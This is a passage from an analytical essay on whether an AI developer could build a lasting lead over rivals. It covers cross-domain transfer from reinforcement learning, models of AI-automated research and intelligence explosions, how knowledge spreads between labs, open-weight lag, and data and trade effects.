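| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
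| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen improved on eight of the 14 and Gemma on four. No single value of w describes these results, because transfer depends on the model as well as on the pair of domains, and it is often negative.

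To find out why, they compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies in its answers to each question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training had made some strategies more common and others rarer. On one programming question, for example, all 16 answers after training used binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range. In their theory, such a shift helps on a new task if the favoured strategies work there and hurts if the task needs one that training suppressed.

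### Whether the gains are new skill

Some apparent transfer is just learning to put answers in the right format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a small model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then gave it a different mathematics test. Its score rose from 13% to 55% after it imitated worked examples, and to 65% after reinforcement learning. But the first score was low largely because the model didn't put its answers in the form the grader required, so much of the 42-point rise after imitation may come from learning that form rather than from better mathematics.

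Training can also bring out ability that a model already has. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Chat requests are unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, so it probably learned most of it in pretraining. A leader gains little lasting advantage from this kind of transfer, because rivals that have pretrained on the same text can bring out the same ability just as easily.

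Most of these experiments measured how well a model performed in other domains, not whether it learned them faster, which is what a leader would need to extend its lead. Cheng, Hao and colleagues come closest to measuring learning speed. When they trained on all six domains together, performance climbed quickly in every domain, which they interpret as positive transfer. But the joint run also updated the weights many more times per problem from a given domain, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from transfer.

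Joint training on all six domains ended up matching or slightly beating single-domain training on most tests. For each domain, the mixture contained the same 3,000 problems used in single-domain training, plus 15,000 from the other five. The extra problems did little harm, but they didn't replace practice in the domain itself. The pattern was similar in the 7- and 32-billion-weight models. Both are small by current standards and they cover a narrow range of sizes, so transfer could be stronger in the largest models.

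A generalist developer can therefore train one model in many skills without much interference between them, but it still has to pay for practice in most domains. This favours developers with large budgets, though a specialist with better access to practice in one field can still compete there.

### How Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions fared

Language models have also changed how the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky looks. Specialised programs used to translate, summarise and answer questions, but models that had only learned to predict web text overtook them at one task after another. Yudkowsky counts this as a victory because, in his view, Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many domains, with little carrying over, and so didn't expect anything like GPT-3 to exist. He says reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position was.

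In the debate, Yudkowsky predicted broad ability, arguing that a machine couldn't match people at biological research unless it could also learn many other jobs. There is less evidence that he predicted a simple design would be enough, and he has since said he was surprised by how little complexity it took.

Hanson better predicted where the ability would come from. As he expected, developers built today's models with enormous amounts of knowledge and computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that, with the right design, a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Anyone who believed him would not have expected developers to spend so much on computers since 2012.

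Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, was a powerful insight, and that researchers who had known about it in 2008 could have got a long way with the computers of the time. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training one. Both points have some merit, but nobody has yet produced a leading general model without a huge amount of training.

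Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc, the hand-built store of common-sense knowledge that Hanson considered promising. Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world, and modern systems have not needed to import it. But Lenat built Cyc because he believed a machine needs to know a great deal before it can learn well, and that idea has held up much better than his method.

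Yudkowsky and Hanson also drew different lessons from AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. Yudkowsky thought it showed how easily a machine could do without centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. Language models, which have much broader abilities, depend heavily on what people have written.

Yudkowsky was more right about how general one model could be, and Hanson about what it would take to build one. But the success of general models doesn't prove that learning one subject helps much with another. Patel suggested to Sutskever that pretraining might already give a model the 10,000 hours of practice, because that practice is somewhere in the text. A model that has practised everything can replace a hundred specialised programs even if each skill helps the others very little. In that case, its developer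 needs enough data and computing power to cover every field, and several companies can buy those.

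## Whether AI research itself has diminishing returns

Skill in most fields may help little elsewhere, but AI research is an exception because a better training method can speed up learning in every field. The leader in AI research could therefore pull away in many domains at once, unless returns to that research fall steeply, in which case the leader slows down and rivals catch up in percentage terms.

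### Forethought's model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI systems can do all the research that improves AI software, while the number of computer chips stays fixed. Software here means everything but the hardware, including network designs, training methods and data. As in the derivation from the economics of ideas, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement takes more work than the last.

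The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, but there are also twice as many AI researchers, so every doubling takes the same time. For other values, each doubling takes longer than the last by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

This is 1.35 at r = 0.7 and 0.82 at r = 1.4. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next ones take:

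| Doubling | Days at r = 0.7 | Days at r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 40 | 25 |
| 3rd | 54 | 20 |
| 4th | 73 | 17 |
| 5th | 98 | 14 |
| Total | 296 | 105 |

After five doublings the software is 32 times as efficient in both cases. At r = 0.7 the sixth doubling takes more than four months. At r = 1.4 it takes 11 days, and the formula gives infinite efficiency on day 167, though physical limits would slow progress before then. In the general growth equation, p = 2 − 1/r, so p is 0.57 at r = 0.7 and 1.29 at r = 1.4.

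Research gets harder in both columns. Even at r = 1.4, each doubling takes 64% more work than the last. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also notes that progress can speed up in calendar time while each improvement takes more effort, for example because more contributors work in parallel. Diminishing returns to AI research therefore don't show that progress will slow down. That depends on whether the work per doubling grows faster than the workforce.

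Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. In the r = 0.7 column, a 30-fold gain takes a bit under a year. Forethought thinks this is perhaps similar to how fast the best AI systems improve today, and today's progress also benefits from more and better chips.

### Where estimates of r come from

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, Epoch AI looked at how much computing power it took to train a system to a given accuracy, and used the number of researchers in the field to represent effort. Its central estimate is 1.4, and its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought lists this with several others:

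| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last estimate, 4, is especially rough. It comes from dividing the median type of algorithm's 28% yearly improvement on large problems by the yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which was about 7%.

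Measuring research effort by the number of researchers can bias the estimate of r in either direction. If the average newcomer was less able than the people already in the field, effort grew more slowly than the headcount, and the true r is higher. If researchers had more computing power each year, some of the progress came from the added computing power, and r would be lower without that contribution.

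Forethought's best guess for r is 1–4, because the estimates leave out some sources of progress, such as better training after the main run and entirely new abilities. It then lowers this to 0.5–2 to account for a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes both columns of the table of doublings.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turns guesses like these into probabilities by drawing many random values for each input. It gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. A commenter on the paper worried that such formal presentation makes crude guesses look like evidence, and complained that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five employees of AI labs. This criticism seems right,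 since the simulation can show what a set of guesses implies but can't make the guesses more reliable. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) also finds the data weak and the models misspecified, and recommends experiments instead.

### Researchers also need computers

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the historical data come from a period when the computing power available for tests was growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into experiments and other training.

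Suppose research effort is the square root of researchers times experiments. If better software doubles the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments, effort rises by only 41%, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. If better software also halves the computing power each experiment needs, effort doubles and the threshold for r is still 1. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether experiments need less computing power as software improves.

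Forethought thinks AI research can keep advancing even when computing power is limited. If a better algorithm lets a laptop train a model that once took a data centre, anyone with a laptop can experiment on models of that size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time to think could catch bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on things that take little computing power, such as prompts and the software around a model.

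These replies are weaker if good algorithms only show their value at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate 2025 paper led by Hans Gundlach, which found that algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. They illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which a model's capability is

C = min(A, T)·T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer gets more computers. In that world, a large number of brilliant AI researchers would soon run out of useful things to do. We don't know how close the real world is to this. An attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power in AI research was inconclusive.

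Training time may also slow progress, since a new model can take months to train. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective computing power. Forethought expects long training runs to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

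### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this hypothesis depends on growth assumptions its defenders have not supported.

One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers doubled chip capacity about every two years, but by one estimate their research productivity fell 18-fold. This is good evidence of diminishing returns, but it also suggests a high r. Capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was roughly 5. Chip progress didn't accelerate, because better chips did not add chip engineers. Once AI does the research, better software adds researchers, so progress would accelerate even if returns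 diminished at the same rate. Software may differ from chips, though, and estimates of r for software are lower.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the hardware behind it. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he says the last fifty years of hardware growth brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so improvement seems to have become harder. He is replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected systems to become easier to improve as they became more powerful, partly because hardware and software had improved so quickly.

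The best answer to Thorstad is that Forethought's loop works even if no individual AI gets smarter, because more efficient software lets more copies run. But this changes the conclusion from smarter AI to more AI labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that modelling a true intelligence explosion remains an important gap. Thorstad could therefore accept an r above 1 and still doubt that anything far beyond human intelligence will follow. Even so, a developer with a billion competent researchers might gain a growing lead over its rivals.

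Bottlenecks are another of his reasons. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where people now struggle to review all the code Claude writes. This bottleneck lasts only until AI can also do the reviewing, but a shortage of chips would be harder to overcome.

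Physical limits will eventually stop any growth, as Thorstad and his opponents agree. At the limit, r is 0. The outcome for rivals depends on how much software can improve before r drops below 1. Nobody has measured this, but Davidson and Houlden assume that total efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over the research, which would leave room for a very large temporary lead.

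Thorstad also thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. *Rebooting the Singularity* defends a more modest version, that AI progress will be rapid for a period after AI systems can contribute to AI research. The modest version needs less evidence, and it matters more here because a year of rapid progress could be enough to change who leads.

### How returns could fall steeply

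The forum post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a reason to doubt that Good's loop, in which each AI designs a better one, would lead to runaway improvement. Suppose the first AI is 10% better than its designers, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on. Every system improves on its designer, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

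Cunningham and colleagues consider it a serious possibility that AI agents working alone will quickly use up the improvements they can find. Two cases make this plausible. In one, an algorithm has little room to improve. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. In the other, AI improves only one part of the process. If training has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them need almost none, training needs about half as much computing power as before and then stops improving until somebody improves the other step. Both cases produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, and the burst might look like the start of an explosion.

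According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its trends have not flattened so far. But as with the Connect Four agents, a steady trend is weak evidence of how near the ceiling is.

### Measurements from 2026

AI systems now do much more AI research than they did a year ago. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The rise is so large that some of it is probably real, but the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how fast research progresses. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of the work, total progress may increase only slightly.

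Cunningham and colleagues estimate the effect on speed. They write the condition for progress to accelerate without extra people or computers as

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. They measure capability with Epoch's index and take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. In Epoch's data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress would accelerate only if those 4.5 points more than doubled research effort, which means raising it by more than about 15% per point.

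To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by about 48% instead of doubling it. They conclude that AI's contribution isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but appears to be growing.

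That conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the measured 9% would exceed it. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the effect would be only about 4% per point, below both thresholds. An average over 16 points could also hide a much larger effect for the latest models.

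Another of their formulas provides a check that doesn't rely on what staff say about themselves. It estimates the effect of capability on research effort by multiplying the share of research spending used to run AI models by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which measures how well more capable models can replace more copies. Even at 0.3, about half of the research budget would have to go to running models before the loop could sustain itself at r = 1. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget on running models would fall slightly short. Developers don't publish this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but didn't give the starting share.

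METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a note about an earlier release of the work, with comments by two of the work's authors. They called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They found none of the evidence for particular bottlenecks overwhelming.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the model and extra money for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work as if for a leading conference and rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

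The agents did the engineering well. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and searched the literature. Nearly all of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their judgement was much worse. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. They rejected promising ideas after small tests, and when AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, they added caveats instead of changing it. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all of the same problems.

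Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own approaches to the questions, knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of AI development is open-ended research rather than improving a known score, which may be the most important gap. AI agents already beat human experts at some tasks with a clear score, such as training a small language model faster. If a developer can make most of its progress that way, the rejected papers don't show much about r. If progress depends on choosing the right question, human judgement still limits the loop.

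Cunningham and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, a "narrow" acceleration in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms and other tasks that are easy to check, but not at most other valuable work. A developer could then have an enormous lead in AI research without having a much better product to sell for legal work, for example.

### A rival six months behind

Suppose two developers follow the same path, but the second reaches full automation of AI research six months after the first. Neither copies the other or gets more computers. The table shows how many times more efficient the leader's software is when the rival reaches full automation, and a year later.

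| r | First doubling takes 1 month: lead at automation | One year later | First doubling takes 6 months: lead at automation | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.4 | no limit | no limit | 2 | 3.2 |

How long the first doubling takes matters as much as r. Forethought estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months and that full automation might shorten this to a month or two. If automation added little speed, a rival six months behind would be at half the leader's level even at r = 1.4, and would have more than a year to find a way to catch up. If the first doubling took one month, the leader would be 14 times ahead of that rival even at r = 0.7, though most of that lead would disappear over the next year.

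The entries without a limit come from the formula and don't describe a real company. Suppose r stays at 1.4 until software is 10,000 times as efficient as at the start, and no further improvement is possible. If the first doubling takes one month, the leader reaches this limit in just over five months, before the rival has automated anything. The rival reaches it six months after the leader, and their software is then equally efficient. In between, the leader has AI researchers thousands of times as efficient as its rival's, and it can use them to win customers, buy chips or design better chips.

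## Whether a leader's knowledge reaches its rivals

Real developers copy each other, unlike the two in the example of a rival six months behind. In the spillover equation, the rate of copying can determine whether a faster learner's percentage lead keeps growing. That rate is probably much higher for a training method than for what an agent's copies have learned from their clients.

### How knowledge spreads

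A developer can learn from a rival in several ways:

| Channel | What the rival gets | Lessons learned on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what the leader publishes | Methods, sometimes a whole model | Few, unless the leader publishes updated weights |
| Hiring the leader's staff | Methods, and knowledge of what failed | Few |
| Trying the leader's product | Hints about how a feature works | Few |
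| Training on the leader's outputs | The leader's answers to whatever the rival asks | Some |
| Seeing that something is possible | A reason to look for it | None |
| Working for the same clients | The same problems and corrections | Many, but slowly |

Suppose agent A's developer has pooled what its copies learned at a thousand law firms. An engineer who leaves for B's developer can explain how the pooling works, but nobody can memorise the changes a million contracts made to the model's weights. B's developer could build the same system, but it would start without having learned from any cases.

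Training on a rival's outputs, which engineers call distillation, can pass on lessons that the leader never published. B's developer could send A thousands of contracts and train its own model to give the same answers. But it has to send contracts that draw on those lessons, and if a lesson concerns a clause that turns up once in a million cases, B's developer probably won't know to ask about it. Distillation also shouldn't pass on A's notes about one client, since those shouldn't appear in its answers to another.

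Patel asked Sutskever whether the first company to build a human-like learner would reveal its method by releasing the learner. Sutskever thought rivals would learn only that something different was possible, and would then have to work out how to do it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted more confidently that rivals could see how an early version of continual learning worked by playing around with it. He expects gradual progress because developers are still improving in-context learning (the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt), which GPT-3 made famous in 2020.

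Sutskever's version implies a longer delay, but he also told Patel that testing a new idea takes far less computing power than building the best system. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 graphics processors, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only after it worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A leader's product can reduce rivals' uncertainty by showing that some idea of the kind works at scale. But Sutskever expects computing power to become one of the big differences between companies once they all use the same approach.

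Outsiders can easily see when staff move, but it's hard to know what knowledge they take with them. Meta tried to buy Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. He refused, and his co-founder became the only person to leave the company for Meta. Outsiders can't tell how much Meta learned from the hire.

### How long leaders have stayed ahead

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

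This seems to support Patel's claim that the biggest companies keep taking turns in first place. But Epoch counts models, and a company can overtake itself. By the scores and release dates in Epoch's data, these models appear to have led from August 2025:

| Model | Developer | Took the lead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 |
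| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 |

OpenAI was behind for only 23 days between August 2025 and June 2026, but its leads were often tiny, and rivals repeatedly came close within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.6, on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex. Claude Fable 5 followed in June with 161.0, and its margin of error overlaps almost completely with GPT-5.5 Pro's. Fast copying would explain why rivals stayed so close, but so would several companies with similar budgets making the same discoveries independently.

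Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, were further behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its test is lenient because it counts an open model as level with an earlier leader unless the leader was significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model has to score higher than the earlier leader. The average gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

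It isn't clear whether this gap is closing. Epoch earlier estimated it at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so by its measure the gap has grown slightly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the gap at four to eight months and concludes that it has narrowed over two years.

The institute's own tests of hacking skill also show a narrowing gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI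 gives this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations.

In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI has seen. AISI warns that its figures can't predict whether open models will catch up to these two, but if the lag stayed the same, one would match them between August and November. However, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, which set a new record for open models, and found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder suggests that a possible reason is distillation, in which a model learns from a rival's answers. That would make sense if distillation passes on common skills more easily than the long chains of decisions in a difficult attack.

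A rival can take business from the leader without fully catching up. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost AISI $15.17 a task at advertised prices, and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pairing, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. *Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a home computer trailed the frontier by a year or less, and infers that a company couldn't hold its market for long with a fixed level of ability. The leader can charge high prices mainly for work that cheaper models can't do yet, so it has to keep improving.

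### What revenue adds

OpenAI's early lead in sales was not secure either. Its revenue was running at $6 billion a year in 2024, according to Sherwood News, while Anthropic put its own at about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI above $40 billion that month, and Axios put it near $70 billion at the end of September.

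These figures are unaudited. Reuters cited one unnamed source, and Axios also relied on unnamed sources. A run rate projects recent revenue over a whole year, so a fast-growing company has earned much less than its run rate over the past twelve months. The two companies may also count sales through partners differently. We can't be sure which was ahead in September. But Anthropic started this period with about a sixth of OpenAI's revenue, and such errors probably can't explain so large a change.

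This is good evidence that an early lead in sales doesn't last by itself, but weaker evidence that the leader's knowledge reached its rivals. Anthropic may have won customers with something it worked out itself, such as better coding agents. The market is also still concentrated, with two companies together selling at a rate of over $100 billion a year. If knowledge passes quickly among a few rich developers and slowly to everyone else, the result could be several large winners instead of one.

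### Whether user data protects a leader

Patel observed that no AI company had gained a lasting lead from chat users or other supposed feedback loops. Economists have studied the same kind of loop in older products, where customers' use improves the product, which attracts more customers. Hagiu and Wright (2020) call this data-enabled learning in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. Some products learn across users, as Google Maps does when it predicts traffic from every driver's journey, while others learn about each user separately, like a thermostat that adapts to a household. An AI agent could do both, by pooling lessons from all its clients and keeping notes on each one.

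In Hagiu and Wright's model, two firms compete on price for the same customers in every period. The value of a firm's product is

v + f(N)

where v is its value without any data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has served the customers, and f rises until there is nothing more to learn. With across-user learning, a firm that wins one period has a bigger advantage in the next, and so keeps winning. But that doesn't always favour the incumbent. An entrant can win the first period by selling at a loss, and will want to if its product is eventually going to be good enough.

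Suppose A's contract reviewer is worth $10,000 a year to a client beyond its running costs, and has stopped improving. B's would be worth $6,000 in its first year, $8,000 in its second and $12,000 a year from then on. To match A's best offer, B has to charge $4,000 less than its running costs in the first year and $2,000 less in the second. After that, it can charge $2,000 more than its running costs every year. If B's investors value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, B gains $10,400 per client in present value, so it enters and takes the market. If they value it at 60 cents, B loses $3,400 per client, so it stays out and A keeps the market.

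If B's reviewer levelled off at $10,000, the same as A's, B would never recover its early losses. So a head start in data can protect an incumbent from a rival that would eventually be just as good, even though saturation would close the gap in skill if the rival kept going. An entrant needs a product that will eventually be better, patient investors, and some confidence about how the product will improve. In the model both firms know in advance how their products will improve, but AI developers don't.

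Hagiu and Wright find that the conditions for winning are the same whether a product learns across clients or about each client separately, but that the winner earns more when it learns across clients. When a product learns about each client separately, clients know that their own choices affect how strong the losing firm will be later, so the winner must offer them a better price. If it learns in both ways, clients also care about what other clients will choose. Switching becomes harder once an agent has learned a client's habits, so the client wants to start with the agent that will learn most from everybody else, and a leader may then win partly because clients expect it to.

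Web search offers some evidence on how much the data itself matters. Google has about 90% of the world market. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal records from its rival, Microsoft's Bing, to measure how results for new queries improved as Bing gathered more data. The share of searches that led to a click rose with the logarithm of the number of queries, so returns were positive but diminishing. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, but call this estimate more speculative than their other findings because it requires strong assumptions.

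To find out why people stay with Google, they ran an experiment with 2,354 desktop users. Among those who normally used Google:

- When researchers asked one group to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing.
- Another group could earn $10 by using Bing for two weeks. Of these, 58% accepted, and a third of those who switched kept Bing when they later had a free choice.
- A further group could earn $10 by changing their default to Bing for two days. Of those who accepted, 46% were still using it two months later. Many preferred it by then, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

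For some people in the two-week group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. They rated Bing's quality lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The results are also consistent with a fall of up to nine points, so quality may matter more than this suggests. In Allcott and colleagues' simulations, giving Bing all of Google's search and click data hardly changed its market share. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality raised it from 11% to 24%.

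In the search engine market, users' habits and inexperience with the alternative seem to protect the leader more than its data does. These users resemble the law firms that chose A in the first year and never switched. Companies that buy AI agents may compare them more carefully than people compare search engines, so habit could matter less.

The comparison with search may also understate the value of data to an AI agent. A click shows only which result somebody preferred, while a lawyer's correction can explain what was wrong and why. Current models don't make much use of such experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that models learn from playing the same complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, again and again. In the feedback loops that disappointed people, developers did most of the learning, by collecting data and training the next model, so those loops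 are a poor guide to what would happen if agents learned well from their own work.

### What developers keep to themselves

Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Suppose a leader uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, and a rival matches it four months after the release. The public record would show a lag of four months, but the real lag would be eight. The extra months matter most if the leader uses the model for AI research.

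A developer can also release a model to selected partners. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, partners in its Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix software faults. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing doesn't prove that Mythos found most of them, but it suggests a model can have large effects before its developer's rivals can buy access to it.

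Other developers have also restricted access to new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, although it planned to admit paying ChatGPT users within days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. At the end of that month, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which Business Today reported would have restricted access at first.

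When a leader restricts release, rivals can't train on outputs they can't obtain or experiment with features they can't use. They can still hire its staff and learn from its announcements what is possible. Restricted release should therefore slow copying without stopping it, and will probably slow the spread of lessons learned on the job more than the spread of methods. The leader also gives up sales and the experience its agents would have gained from more clients.

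### Whether trade limits the leader

Even if no knowledge spread, trade might stop one agent from outgrowing everyone else for long. A company or country usually grows faster if it trades, but its trading partners gain too. Suppose A starts with 1 unit of wealth and the rest of the world has 100, and that every trade benefits both sides equally. Once each has gained 99 units, A has grown 100-fold to 100, while the rest of the world has roughly doubled to 199. Because their gains are equal, the rest of the world always stays 99 units ahead. A therefore never holds more than half of the total, and its growth rate falls towards that of the rest of the world as it gets larger.

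Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are a partial parallel. They grew much faster than the world economy in the late twentieth century, then slowed as their incomes approached those of rich countries. A could refuse to trade, but it would then have to produce everything it needs itself, including chips and electricity. Rivals that did trade would probably outgrow it.

The argument depends heavily on an equal division of the gains. If A kept 80% of them, it would match the rest of the world once the total gain reached 165 units, when each would have 133. Its share would then keep rising towards 80%. How much A can keep depends mainly on whether its clients have an alternative. If B sells an agent that is nearly as good, A has to leave most of the benefit to the client. If nobody else can do the work, A can charge almost its full value. So trade limits a leader much more when rivals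 can also learn what it knows.

Most of the gains from trade would go to A's clients, which could leave A with less than half of all wealth. But the rest of the world isn't a single competitor, so A could still be far richer than any one rival. As with comparative advantage, a developer would also have less reason to trade if it had enough AI copies and robots to do most of the work itself.

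## Whether stronger agents take more from weaker ones

A gap in skill concentrates advantage only if it changes how rewards are divided. Suppose agent A's Elo rating is 100 points above agent B's, so that A wins 64% of their games if there are no draws. If every game pays the winner $1, A earns 64% of the money. If all the money goes to whoever wins more of 101 games, A gets it about 99.8% of the time.

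| A's lead in Elo points | A wins one game | A wins most of 101 games | A wins most of 10,001 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 61% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 64% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

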